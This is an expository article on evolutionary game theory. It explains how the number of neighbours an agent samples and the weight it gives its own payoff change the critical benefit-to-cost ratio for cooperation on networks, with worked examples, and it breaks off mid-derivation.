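# How Much Social Information Agents Sample When They Imitate, and What It Does to Cooperation

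## Games, networks and rules for copying

Evolutionary game theory studies how the mix of behaviours in a population changes when more successful behaviours spread faster. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded the field in 1973 with a paper on animal conflict, and biologists measure success in offspring. The same mathematics describes learning, where behaviours spread because agents look at how others are doing and copy those that do well.

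Many of these models place agents on a network, where each agent plays a game with its neighbours and receives a payoff. Occasionally one agent, the *focal individual*, gets a chance to revise its strategy. Its own strategy and payoff are its *personal information*, and whatever it can see of other agents' strategies and payoffs is its *social information*. The models are usually used to study cooperation, which means giving up some payoff to help another agent. In a large population where everyone meets everyone else, cooperators lose out because defectors receive the same help without giving up any payoff. Cooperators can succeed on a network because local copying places them next to one another. Their chance of success depends heavily on what information the focal individual uses before it copies.

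### The donation game and the public goods game

In the donation game, two players meet. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, and a defector does nothing. The table gives the payoff to the player on the left, in general and for b = 5 and c = 1.

| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | b − c = 4 | −c = −1 |
| Defector | b = 5 | 0 |

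Against a cooperator, a player earns 4 by cooperating and 5 by defecting; against a defector, the payoffs are −1 and 0. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, yet two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn nothing. The advantage of defecting always equals c, whatever the opponent does. Not all prisoner's dilemmas have this property, and much of the exact theory relies on it.

The public goods game is the version for groups. Each of n members contributes either c or nothing to a common pot. The pot grows by a factor r, and all members share it equally, whether or not they contributed. With five players, c = 1 and r = 3, a contribution of 1 becomes 3, of which the contributor gets back 0.6, so contributing loses 0.4 whatever the others do. If all five contribute, each has a net gain of 2. If only four do, the fifth player gains 2.4 and each contributor gains 1.4.

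This is a dilemma only while r lies between 1 and the group size. In a group of five with r = 6, each unit contributed returns 1.2 to the player who contributed it, so a purely selfish player would contribute. At r = 0.8 the pot shrinks, so even if all five contribute, they end up with less than if they had all kept their money. EvoLudo's online tutorial *Volunteering in Public Goods games* describes how, in games that people may opt out of, groups sometimes shrink to fewer than r members, and contributing then becomes the better choice.

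On a network, each agent usually hosts one public goods game for itself and its neighbours. An agent with d neighbours therefore plays in d + 1 groups, and its payoff depends partly on agents two links away. In a well-mixed population, cooperators need the multiplication factor r to reach the group size, but on a network they can survive when r is well below that, according to the review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017).

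### Networks, payoffs and fitness

An agent's degree, d, is its number of neighbours. In a regular network, all agents have the same degree. This is 2 on a ring, 4 on a square grid whose edges wrap round, and N − 1 in a complete network, where each of the N agents neighbours all the others. Theorists like regular networks because every agent plays the same number of games, which removes one source of unequal payoffs.

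Regular networks of the same degree can differ in clustering. The clustering coefficient, C, is the fraction of pairs of an agent's neighbours that are also neighbours of each other. On the square grid, no such pairs are linked, so C = 0. On a ring where each agent is linked to the two nearest agents on either side, the degree is also 4, but three of the six pairs of neighbours are linked, so C = 0.5.

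An agent's payoff combines the results of all its games. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) adds the results up, while *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) averages them. On a regular network, the choice only rescales all payoffs by the same factor. For example, if b = 5, c = 1 and two of an agent's four neighbours cooperate, the average payoff is (2 × 5 − 4 × 1)/4 = 1.5 for a cooperator and (2 × 5)/4 = 2.5 for a defector.

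Payoffs then translate into fitness, the number that governs how likely others are to copy an agent. A common formula is

F = exp(δ × payoff),

where δ is the intensity of selection. The exponential keeps fitness positive even when the payoff is negative. With δ = 0 every agent has a fitness of 1 and copying is blind to payoffs. With δ = 0.01 the two agents just described have fitnesses of about 1.015 and 1.025. Someone choosing between them in proportion to fitness would pick the defector 50.25% of the time. This is weak selection, in which payoffs shift the odds of copying only slightly.

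Ohtsuki and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that any one game contributes only a small part of an individual's overall success. The assumption also makes the problem solvable, because close to δ = 0 theorists can treat payoffs as a small disturbance to random copying. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) point out in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* that at general intensities the computation grows exponentially and is feasible only on special structures such as stars. The field's exact results therefore describe agents who respond only weakly to payoffs, and they may not carry over to agents who respond strongly.

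### When selection favours cooperators

If agents change strategy only by copying, the population must end up all cooperating or all defecting, because nobody can copy a strategy that has died out. The fixation probability of cooperation, ρ<sub>C</sub>, is the chance that the whole population ends up cooperating when it starts with one cooperator placed at random among N − 1 defectors. ρ<sub>D</sub> is the corresponding chance for one defector among cooperators.

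When payoffs have no effect, both fixation probabilities equal 1/N, because everybody's final strategy traces back through successive copies to one of the N original agents, and on a regular network each of them is equally likely to be that source. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) counted selection in a game as favouring a strategy if its fixation probability exceeds 1/N. Wang, Zhou and colleagues compare the two strategies directly in their model, where **cooperators are favoured when their fixation probability exceeds that of defectors**, ρ<sub>C</sub> > ρ<sub>D</sub>. For the donation game under weak selection, the two tests always agree.

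Chen (2013), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, derived a formula for the probability of fixation under the death-birth rule, a copying rule described below. For 100 agents of degree 4, with b = 5, c = 1 and a selection intensity of 0.001 (with summed payoffs and fitness linear in payoff), a lone cooperator takes over with probability 1.034% and a lone defector with probability 0.966%.

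Being "favoured" gives the cooperator only a small advantage here, and it still fails to take over the population about 99 times in 100. If agents also switch strategy at random on rare occasions, the population in this example spends about 52% of its time cooperating over the long run. Taylor, Day and Wild (2007), in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, use this link between fixation probabilities and long-run frequencies, which holds when random switching is rare and payoff effects are small.

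### One update under three rules

As an example, eight agents occupy the corners of a cube, each with three neighbours along the edges. Three of the four agents on the top face cooperate. The fourth defects, as do all four on the bottom face. The defector on the top face is next to revise its strategy.

With b = 5, c = 1 and averaged payoffs, this focal individual earns 3.33, the highest payoff on the cube, because two of its three neighbours help it. Each of those two cooperators gets help from one neighbour and helps all three, so it earns (5 − 3)/3 = 0.67. The focal individual's third neighbour, the defector directly below, has only defectors around it and earns 0. With δ = 0.1, which is larger than weak selection would allow but makes the differences visible, the fitnesses are 1.396 for the focal individual, 1.069 for each cooperating neighbour and 1 for the defecting one.

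Under the *death-birth rule*, the focal individual gives up its own strategy and copies a neighbour, chosen from all its neighbours with probability proportional to fitness. (In the biological version that gives the rule its name, the focal individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the vacancy with offspring.) It becomes a cooperator with probability 2 × 1.069/(2 × 1.069 + 1), or 68.1%. Copying a neighbour at random would give 66.7%, so payoffs slightly favour cooperation here. The focal individual's own 3.33 has no effect.

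The *imitation rule* adds the focal individual to the list of candidates, where it competes on equal terms with its neighbours and keeps its strategy if it wins. Its high fitness now enters the denominator, so the chance of becoming a cooperator is 2.138/(2.138 + 1 + 1.396), or 47.2%, compared with 50% under blind copying.

Under the *pairwise-comparison rule*, the focal individual compares its payoff with that of only one neighbour, picked at random. It copies that neighbour with probability F<sub>neighbour</sub>/(F<sub>neighbour</sub> + F<sub>own</sub>), which equals 1/(1 + exp(−δ × payoff difference)). *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) adopted this formula from statistical physics for finite populations. Here the chance of picking a cooperator is two in three and the chance of then copying it is 43.4%, so the focal individual becomes a cooperator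 28.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% if it ignored payoffs.

| Rule | What the focal individual has to know | Turns cooperator, blind copying | Turns cooperator, with payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | Strategy and payoff of every neighbour | 66.7% | 68.1% |
| Imitation | Strategy and payoff of every neighbour, and its own | 50.0% | 47.2% |
| Pairwise comparison | Strategy and payoff of one neighbour, and its own | 33.3% | 28.9% |

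The same agent in the same position leans towards cooperation under the first rule and away from it under the other two. Other arrangements can have the opposite effect. For example, if the whole top face cooperates, each cooperator earns 2.33 and each defector 1.67, so even pairwise comparison favours cooperators. Finding which strategy selection favours in the long run therefore requires averaging over the arrangements that the copying process produces, rather than examining a single update.

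### The puzzle of the three thresholds

Ohtsuki and colleagues did this averaging with a method called pair approximation, which tracks how often neighbouring agents hold the same strategy and ignores larger patterns. For the death-birth rule the argument is short. Take a cooperator and a defector competing for the same focal individual to copy them. Each has d − 1 other neighbours. Copying makes neighbours alike, and under weak selection the calculation gives the cooperator, on average, exactly one more cooperator among those others than the defector has. That is worth b. Against it stands the cost of helping all d neighbours, which is cd. (The focal individual itself gives the same to both, so it drops out.) The cooperator comes out ahead when b > cd, or

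b/c > d.

The result holds for weak selection in populations much larger than d. The *critical ratio*, (b/c)\*, is the benefit-to-cost ratio above which selection favours cooperators, so a lower value is better for cooperation. Ohtsuki and colleagues found a critical ratio of d + 2 under the imitation rule. They suggest remembering this by treating each agent as its own neighbour through a loop. Counting both ends of the loop as links gives each agent d + 2 links.

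No critical ratio exists for pairwise comparison. In *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006) showed that under weak selection this rule leads to the same dynamics as "birth-death" updating, in which an agent reproduces in proportion to its fitness and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Defectors always win under both rules. Wang, Zhou and colleagues later calculated the formal critical ratio for pairwise comparison in a population of N agents as 1 − N. This is negative, so no positive benefit, however large, would be enough to favour cooperation.

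On a large network of degree 4, with b = 5 and c = 1, selection favours cooperators under the death-birth rule but opposes them under the imitation rule, where selection favours them only if b/c exceeds 6. Under pairwise comparison, selection would oppose them even if b were 5,000.

How solid are these thresholds? Ohtsuki and colleagues checked theirs against simulations on rings, grids and several kinds of random network, with 100 agents and (for the death-birth rule) also with 500, and a million runs for each estimate. The agreement was good, and better in the larger populations. But pair approximation strictly applies only to infinite networks without closed loops, which leaves room for doubt about real ones. Taylor and colleagues removed much of it for the death-birth rule by a different method, adding up the effects of an act of help on everyone in the population, weighted by relatedness.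 For highly symmetric networks of any size they obtained

(b/c)\* = d(N − 2)/(N − 2d).

This ratio approaches d as N grows, but cooperation needs a much higher ratio in small populations. In Taylor and colleagues' example of two linked rings with degree 3, the critical ratio is 3.4 with 36 agents and 6 with 10. On the cube, which has eight agents, it is 9. So although the update in the worked example was favourable, selection in that population opposes, on balance, a cooperator with b/c = 5. If N is no larger than 2d, no ratio is high enough. This includes the complete network, which agrees with the classical result that defectors win when everybody meets everybody.

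Chen then proved both the death-birth and the imitation thresholds for every regular network, with exact corrections for population size. In the donation game, these thresholds depend only on the degree and the number of agents, not on clustering.

| Rule | Critical ratio, large network | Critical ratio, N = 100 and d = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | d | 4.26 |
| Imitation | d + 2 | 6.56 |
| Pairwise comparison | none | none (formally −99) |

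The mathematical results hold under their assumptions, but it was still puzzling that such small changes to a model mattered so much. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, found this troubling from a biological point of view. Death-birth and birth-death updating differ only in which event comes first, and real populations keep to neither order, yet cooperation can evolve under death-birth updating but not under birth-death updating.

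Pairwise comparison differs from the death-birth rule in two ways: the focal individual sees one neighbour instead of all of them, and it also weighs its own result. The thresholds alone don't show which change harms cooperation. Under the imitation rule, the focal individual still sees all its neighbours but also weighs its own result, and the critical ratio is only 2 higher than under the death-birth rule. This hints that seeing fewer neighbours does more harm. To separate the two effects, Wang, Zhou and colleagues built the *partial-sample rule* (they call it "imitation with incomplete social information"), in which both the number of neighbours seen and the weight on one's own result can vary.

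"Incomplete information" here means that the focal individual sees the strategies and payoffs of only some of its neighbours. This differs from John Harsanyi's use of the term in game theory, where players are unsure of one another's types, such as their preferences, and choose strategies based on their beliefs about those types.

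## Sampling some of one's neighbours in the donation game

The partial-sample rule has two settings. The sample size, s, is the number of neighbours whose strategies and payoffs the focal individual sees when it revises its strategy, from one to all d. It sees a random draw of neighbours, so it cannot pick out those who seem to be doing well. The own weight, θ, is the share of weight it gives to its own result, from 0 up to but not including 1 (at θ = 1 nobody would copy anyone). In the basic model all agents use the same s and θ.

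### The copying probability

The focal individual splits a total weight of 1 among the candidates. Its own strategy gets θ, and the sampled neighbours share the rest equally, at (1 − θ)/s each. It multiplies each candidate's weight by that candidate's fitness and chooses in proportion to the results. The chance of copying a particular sampled neighbour j is therefore

P(copy j) = (1 − θ)F<sub>j</sub> / [(1 − θ) × (total fitness of the sample) + θ × s × F<sub>own</sub>].

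If an agent copies none of the neighbours it samples, it keeps its strategy. When payoffs have no effect, the chance that it copies one of them is 1 − θ, whatever the sample size.

On the cube from the earlier example, the focal individual is a defector with a fitness of 1.396. Two of its three neighbours are cooperators with fitness 1.069 and the third is a defector with fitness 1. Suppose s = 2 and θ = 0.5, so that each sampled neighbour has a weight of 0.25. Three samples are equally likely. One of them contains both cooperators, and the focal individual then turns cooperator with probability

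0.5 × 1.069 / (0.5 × 1.069 + 0.5 × 1.396) = 43.4%.

The other two samples contain one cooperator and the defector. In those cases the probability is

0.25 × 1.069 / (0.25 × 1.069 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.396) = 22.0%.

The average over the three samples is 29.1%, compared with 33.3% under blind copying. This figure changes little with sample size when θ stays at 0.5. It is 28.9% with one neighbour (pairwise comparison) and 29.2% with all three. Setting the own weight θ to 0 has a much larger effect. With s = 2, the focal individual then becomes a cooperator 67.8% of the time, slightly above the blind rate of 66.7%, so taking payoffs into account now makes cooperation more likely.

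### The older rules as special cases

| Rule | Sample size s | Own weight θ |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | d | 0 |
| Imitation | d | 1/(d + 1) |
| Pairwise comparison | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pure chance | 1 | 0 |

Under pure chance, the focal individual sees one random neighbour and always copies it. Payoffs cannot matter because there is nothing to compare.

The imitation and pairwise-comparison rules both give every candidate, including the focal individual, the same weight, so θ = 1/(s + 1). This is the *equal-weights* case. With six neighbours, the own weight is 1/7 under the imitation rule but 1/2 under pairwise comparison, because the total is split among fewer candidates. Moving from the imitation rule to pairwise comparison therefore shrinks the sample and more than triples the own weight. We cannot attribute the difference in their thresholds (d + 2 for imitation, none for pairwise comparison)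 to the smaller sample alone.

### The critical ratio

For the donation game on a regular network, under weak selection, Wang, Zhou and colleagues obtained

(b/c)\* = [2θ(N − 1) + (1 − θ)·a·d(N − 2)] / [(1 − θ)·a·(N − 2d) − 2θ], where a = (s − 1)/[s(d − 1)].

They derived it by following expected payoffs along random walks that start from a cooperator. Sample size affects the threshold only through a, which rises from 0 at s = 1 to 1/d at s = d. Clustering does not affect it, as with the older thresholds. The formula applies whenever θ is above 0 or s is above 1. Otherwise imitation is pure chance, the numerator and denominator are both zero, and no threshold exists because there is no selection.

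Separate work supports part of the formula. Wang, Zhu and Szolnoki (2023), in *The conflict between self-interaction and updating passivity in the evolution of cooperation*, studied agents who see all their neighbours but give themselves an adjustable weight. Their threshold, in the notation used here, is d(N − 2 + Nθ)/(N − 2d − Nθ), which matches the partial-sample formula at s = d. Wang (2026), in *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation*, gave a formula for populations where cooperators and defectors have different sample sizes, and it reduces to the same expression when the two sizes are equal.

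The table gives the critical ratio for 100 agents with six neighbours each.

| Sample size s | θ = 0 | Equal weights, θ = 1/(s + 1) | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pure chance | none (−99) | none (−99) |
| 2 | 6.68 | 20.2 | 37.8 |
| 3 | 6.68 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| 4 | 6.68 | 10.8 | 25.6 |
| 5 | 6.68 | 9.8 | 24.2 |
| 6 | 6.68 | 9.1 | 23.4 |

Cooperation does best when agents give no weight to their own results (θ = 0) and sample any number of neighbours from two up. When agents give their own results some weight, larger samples help cooperation, but with quickly diminishing returns. Under equal weights, a third visible neighbour lowers the threshold by about 7, and a sixth lowers it by about 0.6.

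This is consistent with the older finding that large neighbourhoods are bad for cooperation. That finding concerns degree, which is the number of neighbours an agent plays with, while sample size is the number it looks at. Increasing degree raises the critical ratio, and seeing more of those neighbours partly offsets the rise. In a large population with equal weights, the ratio is 6 for agents who have four neighbours and see all four. It rises to 12.7 if they have eight neighbours and still see only four, and falls to 10 if they see all eight.

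### Why the sample size drops out when θ = 0

With θ = 0, the factor a appears in every remaining term and cancels, leaving the death-birth threshold, d(N − 2)/(N − 2d). By this measure, comparing two random neighbours is therefore as good for cooperation as comparing all six.

The measure shows only which strategy selection favours, however, and sample size still affects how strongly selection favours it. An agent who samples two neighbours often finds that both have the same strategy, in which case their payoffs don't affect what the agent does next. At θ = 0, the effect of payoffs on the fixation probabilities is proportional to (s − 1)/s, so with six neighbours a sample of two produces 60% of the effect of a full sample. For N = 100, d = 6, b = 10, c = 1 and δ = 0.01, the fixation formula of Wang, Zhu and Szolnoki gives a lone cooperator a 1.24% probability of taking over if agents see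 all their neighbours and 1.15% if they sample two. Both are above the 1% expected from chance alone. The threshold doesn't change because a smaller sample reduces the advantage without ever changing its sign.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, found the same independence for two-player games in general. They consider agents who ignore their own results, and their model covers ordinary networks as a special case. Write R for the payoff when both players cooperate, P when both defect, S for a cooperator who meets a defector and T for a defector who meets a cooperator. For any sample of two or more, selection favours cooperators if

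(d + 1)R + (d − 1)S > (d − 1)T + (d + 1)P.

In the donation game this condition becomes b/c > d, but the general condition also covers games where the advantage of defecting depends on what the opponent does, such as the snowdrift game. There, a job worth b to each player gets done if at least one of them works, and two workers split the cost c. With six neighbours the condition is b/c > 1.21, again for every sample size from two to six. So the result holds beyond the special payoffs of the donation game, though it still requires agents to ignore their own payoffs.

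### Separating sample size from own weight

Reading down the equal-weights column of the table, it is tempting to credit the whole fall from 20.2 to 9.1 to better information about others. But θ also falls, from 1/3 to 1/7, as the sample grows from two to six. The two effects are easiest to separate in a large population, where the formula simplifies to

(b/c)\* = d + 2θs(d − 1) / [(1 − θ)(s − 1)].

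The critical ratio is the death-birth value, d, plus a penalty for considering one's own payoff. With d = 6 and a fixed own weight of 0.5, it falls from 26 when agents sample two neighbours to 18 when they sample all six. With equal weights, it falls from 16 to 8 over the same range.

The penalty is a product in which sample size and own weight have separate factors. As s rises from two to six under equal weights, the sample-size factor, s/(s − 1), falls from 2 to 1.2, and the own-weight factor, θ/(1 − θ), falls from 1/2 to 1/6. Together they cut the penalty from 10 to 2, a factor of five. The larger sample contributes a factor of about 1.7 and the lower own weight a factor of 3, so most of the apparent benefit of seeing more neighbours under equal weights comes from the focal individual giving itself less weight.

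Wang, Zhou and colleagues' general claim that more social information favours cooperation when agents also use personal information still holds at any fixed θ above 0, but the effect is smaller than in their equal-weights figures. Because s/(s − 1) falls from 2 towards 1 as the sample grows, sampling more than two neighbours can at most halve the penalty, however many neighbours there are.

Cooperation can be favoured only if agents sample at least two neighbours. As s approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit, and at s = 1 no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation if the own weight is above 0. Removing the own weight from pairwise comparison while keeping s = 1 leaves the outcome to chance, which doesn't favour cooperators either. Raising the sample to six while keeping θ = 0.5 gives a high but finite threshold of 18 in a large population. This answers the question that the three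 older thresholds left open. A second neighbour is necessary for cooperation, and once agents sample two or more, most of the remaining penalty comes from the own weight.

### Negative thresholds and small populations

Wang explains that when the critical ratio is negative, selection favours the nominal cooperators only if b is also negative and b/c is below the critical ratio. Such an agent gives up some of its own payoff to harm its neighbours, which biologists call spite. At a critical ratio of −99, it would have to inflict more than 99 units of harm on each neighbour for every unit of payoff it gives up. A negative critical ratio is therefore much worse for cooperation than a high positive one, even though it is numerically lower.

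Thresholds turn negative when the denominator of the formula does. Under equal weights, cooperation has a positive threshold only if

s > (N − 2)/(N − 2d),

given that N is larger than 2d. In a big population the right-hand side is close to 1, and a sample of two is enough. With 100 agents of degree 6 it is 1.11, so two still suffices. In a population of 20 with the same degree, it is 18/8 = 2.25, and agents have to see at least three neighbours. The critical ratios there are 67.7 for s = 3, 36.7 for s = 4, 28.3 for s = 5 and 24.3 for s = 6. If agents ignored their own results, the threshold would be 13.5 for any sample of two or more.

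In very small populations, a threshold may exist only if agents sample more neighbours than they have. On the cube, where N = 8 and d = 3, s would have to exceed 3, so there is no threshold under equal weights even when agents see all their neighbours. The death-birth rule, by contrast, gives the same population a threshold of 9.

The own weight θ also has a ceiling, and cooperation has a positive threshold only below it. For 100 agents of degree 6, the ceiling is about 0.81 with samples of two and 0.88 with full samples. The threshold climbs towards infinity as θ nears the ceiling and is negative above it. Wang, Zhu and Szolnoki found the same behaviour for full samples, where the ceiling is 1 − 2d/N. In an infinite population there is no ceiling, and the full-sample threshold d(1 + θ)/(1 − θ) is finite for every θ below 1, though it reaches 114 with six neighbours and θ = 0.9.

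As θ approaches 1 in a finite population, the critical ratio approaches 1 − N for every sample size and degree. The complete network has exactly this ratio at any s and θ for which payoffs matter. So when agents rely almost entirely on their own results, a sparse network gives cooperators no advantage over a fully mixed population. Wang, Zhou and colleagues note a similar pattern in models of agents who learn only from their own record.

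A high own weight hurts cooperation because whether an agent keeps its strategy depends on its own payoff, and a defector next to cooperators tends to have a good one. An agent with θ = 0.99 also copies somebody only about once in a hundred opportunities, but slow updating alone wouldn't change the fixation probabilities. If agents skipped 99 of every 100 opportunities at random and used the death-birth rule on the remaining one, the population would just take a hundred times as long to settle.

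Giving weight to oneself can instead favour cooperation if the weight also applies to the game. Wang, Zhu and Szolnoki let agents play against their own strategy as well as against their neighbours, which they justify for biological populations by the closeness of parents and offspring. Cooperators do well against themselves, so self-play lowers the critical ratio. If the weight on self-play equals the own weight in copying, the benefit of self-play outweighs the harm from copying less from others. With both weights at 0.5 and six neighbours in a large population, the critical ratio is 1.9, compared with 18 without self-play. The finding that own weight harms cooperation therefore applies to agents who play only with others, which is the usual assumption.

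### Checking the formula by simulation

Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested the formula on regular networks of 100 agents with six neighbours each, using a selection intensity of 0.01. Their Julia code, published with the paper, calculates the fixation probabilities of both strategies. They plotted the difference ρ<sub>C</sub> − ρ<sub>D</sub> against b/c, fitted a straight line for each sample size and compared the point where the line crosses zero with the predicted threshold.

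With θ = 0, the crossing point was the same for every sample size above one. Under equal weights, it moved to lower values of b/c as the sample grew, as the formula predicts. The theoretical curves for networks of degree 15 all start at 21 when θ = 0 and spread apart as θ increases, with smaller samples rising faster. Simulations on irregular networks gave the same qualitative results.

These runs are a good check on the mathematics, and they go a little beyond the limit in which the formula is exact. At the threshold of 20.2 for samples of two, with c = 1, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 19.2 and has a fitness of 1.21, while one surrounded by defectors has a fitness of 0.99. Payoffs therefore shift the odds of copying by about a fifth, which is no longer a tiny effect. But the simulated agents follow the same rule as the theoretical ones, so the agreement is not evidence about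 whether real people or animals copy in this way.

### Is this the imitation rule on a reweighted network?

Partial sampling might not be new if seeing two of six neighbours has the same effect, on average, as seeing all six through weaker links. To test this, Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared their rule with a version of the imitation rule in which the focal individual always sees every neighbour, but gives weight θ<sub>self</sub> to itself and θ<sub>n</sub> to each neighbour, with θ<sub>self</sub> + dθ<sub>n</sub> = 1.

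When payoffs matter strongly, the two rules clearly differ, because someone with a partial sample will sometimes miss the best performer. Under weak selection the answer is less obvious. Only the initial response of each copying probability to a small change in payoffs counts, and two different rules could share it. Matching the effect of the focal individual's own payoff requires

θ(1 − θ) = θ<sub>self</sub>(1 − θ<sub>self</sub>),

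and matching the effect that one neighbour's payoff has on the chance of copying another requires

(1 − θ)²(s − 1)/[s(d − 1)] = (1 − θ<sub>self</sub>)θ<sub>n</sub>.

The upper equation leaves two possibilities, θ<sub>self</sub> = θ and θ<sub>self</sub> = 1 − θ. If θ<sub>self</sub> = θ, the lower equation holds only for s = d, when the sample includes every neighbour. If θ<sub>self</sub> = 1 − θ, it holds for only one own weight at each sample size. With six neighbours and a sample of two, for example, that weight is θ ≈ 0.44. For all other settings, no choice of weights satisfies both equations, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the partial-sample rule is in general a new kind of imitation rule.

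The proof is correct, but it compares the two rules at the same selection intensity, and a change in intensity doesn't move a weak-selection threshold. If the intensity may differ, a match always exists for θ above 0 and s above 1. The reweighted rule has the same critical ratio when

θ<sub>self</sub>/(1 − θ<sub>self</sub>) = [θ/(1 − θ)] × s(d − 1)/[d(s − 1)].

For six neighbours, a sample of two and θ = 0.5, this gives θ<sub>self</sub> = 0.625. With 100 agents, both rules then have a critical ratio of 37.8. Selection favours the same strategy under both rules, but they differ in how often agents copy and how strongly payoffs affect the outcome.

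Sampling fewer neighbours therefore has the same effect as increasing the own weight, at least on regular networks under weak selection. If the own weight is 0, the sample size has no effect on the threshold. If it is above 0, the equivalent own weight approaches 1 as the sample shrinks towards a single neighbour, so pairwise comparison has the same critical ratio, 1 − N, as agents who give almost no weight to their neighbours.

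## Why wider samples help: rivals one and two links away

Under the partial-sample rule, agents are in effect rivals, because a strategy spreads only when someone chooses it over another. Some rivals are neighbours, since the focal individual chooses between its own strategy and that of a neighbour it has sampled. Others are two links apart, since the focal individual also chooses between the strategies of two of its neighbours. On average, a cooperator loses to its neighbours however large the benefit is, but it can beat rivals two links away. A wider sample helps cooperation by giving these two-link contests more influence.

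### Two contests in one update

Suppose the focal individual has drawn its sample. Under weak selection, payoffs shift its chance of copying a sampled neighbour j in proportion to the gap between j's payoff and the weighted average payoff of all the candidates. That average gives weight θ to the focal individual's own payoff and 1 − θ to the mean payoff of the sample, so the gap splits into two parts:

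θ × (j's payoff − focal individual's payoff) + (1 − θ) × (j's payoff − sample mean).

The θ term compares two neighbours, and the 1 − θ term compares j with the other members of the sample, who are each two links from j through the focal individual.

A cooperator competes with rivals one link away both as the focal individual, when it may keep its strategy or adopt a neighbour's, and as a sampled neighbour, when the focal individual may copy it. It competes with rivals two links away only as a sampled neighbour, against the rest of the sample, to be copied by the focal individual.

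Wang, Zhou and colleagues added up these contests over the whole population. They found that weak selection favours cooperators if

2θ(s/d)(u<sub>0</sub> − u<sub>1</sub>) + (1 − θ)[(s − 1)/(d − 1)](u<sub>0</sub> − u<sub>2</sub>) > 0.

Here u<sub>0</sub> is the average payoff of a cooperator, u<sub>1</sub> is that of a random neighbour of a cooperator, and u<sub>2</sub> is that of a random neighbour of that neighbour. The factor 2 reflects the two roles in the one-link contest. The fraction s/d is the chance that a particular neighbour is in the sample, and (s − 1)/(d − 1) is the chance that a second neighbour is also in it, given that the cooperator is.

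The remaining task is to find the two payoff differences, which depend on how cooperators and defectors are arranged. That arrangement changes with every update. Under weak selection, theorists can calculate it as if agents ignored payoffs when copying, then work out which way payoffs would shift it.

### Tracing two strategies to a common source

An agent copied its current strategy from a neighbour, which had copied it from one of its own neighbours, and so on back to the start. When agents copy blindly, every neighbour is equally likely to be the source, so the strategy's path back through the network is a random walk.

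We can also trace two agents' strategies back together. If the two walks arrive at the same agent, both strategies come from that agent, and the walks are identical from there back. Mathematicians call these walks *coalescing random walks*. Two agents whose walks soon meet have a recent common source and probably still share a strategy. If the walks take a long time to meet, the strategies may have come from different agents in the original population, one of which may have been the lone cooperator.

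*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) made this exact for the death-birth rule. One cooperator is placed at random, and the agents copy blindly until only one strategy is left. Two random walkers start at two given agents, and at each step one of the walkers, chosen at random, moves. The expected number of steps before the walkers meet equals the expected number of updates during which the two agents have different strategies.

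We write t<sub>n</sub> for this number when the two agents are at the ends of a random walk of n steps. An agent never differs from itself, so t<sub>0</sub> = 0. On a regular network, simple arithmetic gives the next three values, t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub> and t<sub>3</sub>.

To find t<sub>1</sub>, we start both walkers on the same agent. In the long run they are equally likely to be at any pair of positions, so they are together 1/N of the time, and the average gap between meetings is N steps. The first of these steps takes one walker to a neighbour, leaving an average of N − 1 steps until they meet again, so t<sub>1</sub> = N − 1.

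When the walkers are on neighbouring agents, the next step puts them at the two ends of a two-step walk and uses up one step of the wait, so t<sub>2</sub> = t<sub>1</sub> − 1 = N − 2. The wait is slightly shorter than t<sub>1</sub> because a two-step walk ends where it began one time in d. Both ends are then the same agent, and the wait is zero.

To find t<sub>3</sub>, we add one more step. If the walkers are apart, the remaining wait again falls by 1. With probability 1/d they are already together, so the step separates them and the wait rises from 0 to N − 1. Averaging the two cases gives t<sub>3</sub> = N − 3 + N/d.

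With 100 agents and six neighbours each, the three values are 99, 98 and 113.7 updates. Each is an average over many short runs, in which the lone cooperator's strategy soon dies out, and a few very long ones. If agents give weight to their own results, they copy less often and all the times grow by the same factor, 1/(1 − θ). This doesn't affect the comparison, because payoffs then also influence copying proportionally less often.

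### What a cooperator loses and gains

Allen and colleagues suggest interpreting these times from a cooperator's point of view. The cooperator loses c throughout a run, while another agent loses c only when it also cooperates. Each also receives b in proportion to the share of its own neighbours who cooperate.

Compare the cooperator with a neighbour in the population of 100. The neighbour has the other strategy for 99 updates and saves c in each of them. It also gets slightly more help. The cooperator's neighbours differ from it for 99 updates on average, but the neighbour's neighbours differ from it for only 98, since one of the six is the cooperator itself. The difference in payoff is therefore proportional to −99c − b, or in general

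u<sub>0</sub> − u<sub>1</sub> ∝ −c(N − 1) − b.

Both terms are negative, so the cooperator always loses this comparison. A larger benefit increases the cooperator's disadvantage, because it is helping the agent it competes with.

A rival two links away saves the cost for 98 updates. Its neighbours, though, are three steps from the cooperator and differ from it for 113.7 updates, compared with 99 for the cooperator's own neighbours. The cooperator thus has 14.7 more updates' worth of help, and the difference is proportional to −98c + 14.7b. In general,

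u<sub>0</sub> − u<sub>2</sub> ∝ −c(N − 2) + b(N/d − 2).

The cooperator wins this comparison if b/c exceeds 98/14.67, or 6.68, the death-birth threshold for this population. The benefit helps the cooperator only when N is larger than 2d, because in a smaller population a rival two links away is too likely to share the cooperator's helpers.

The derivation also explains why clustering does not affect thresholds in the donation game. The times up to t<sub>3</sub> depend on the chance that a walk returns to its start within two steps, and a walk around a triangle takes three steps.

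### Putting the two together

The selection condition keeps its sign if we multiply it by d/s. Inserting the two payoff differences then gives

2θ[−c(N − 1) − b] + (1 − θ){d(s − 1)/[s(d − 1)]}[−c(N − 2) + b(N/d − 2)] > 0.

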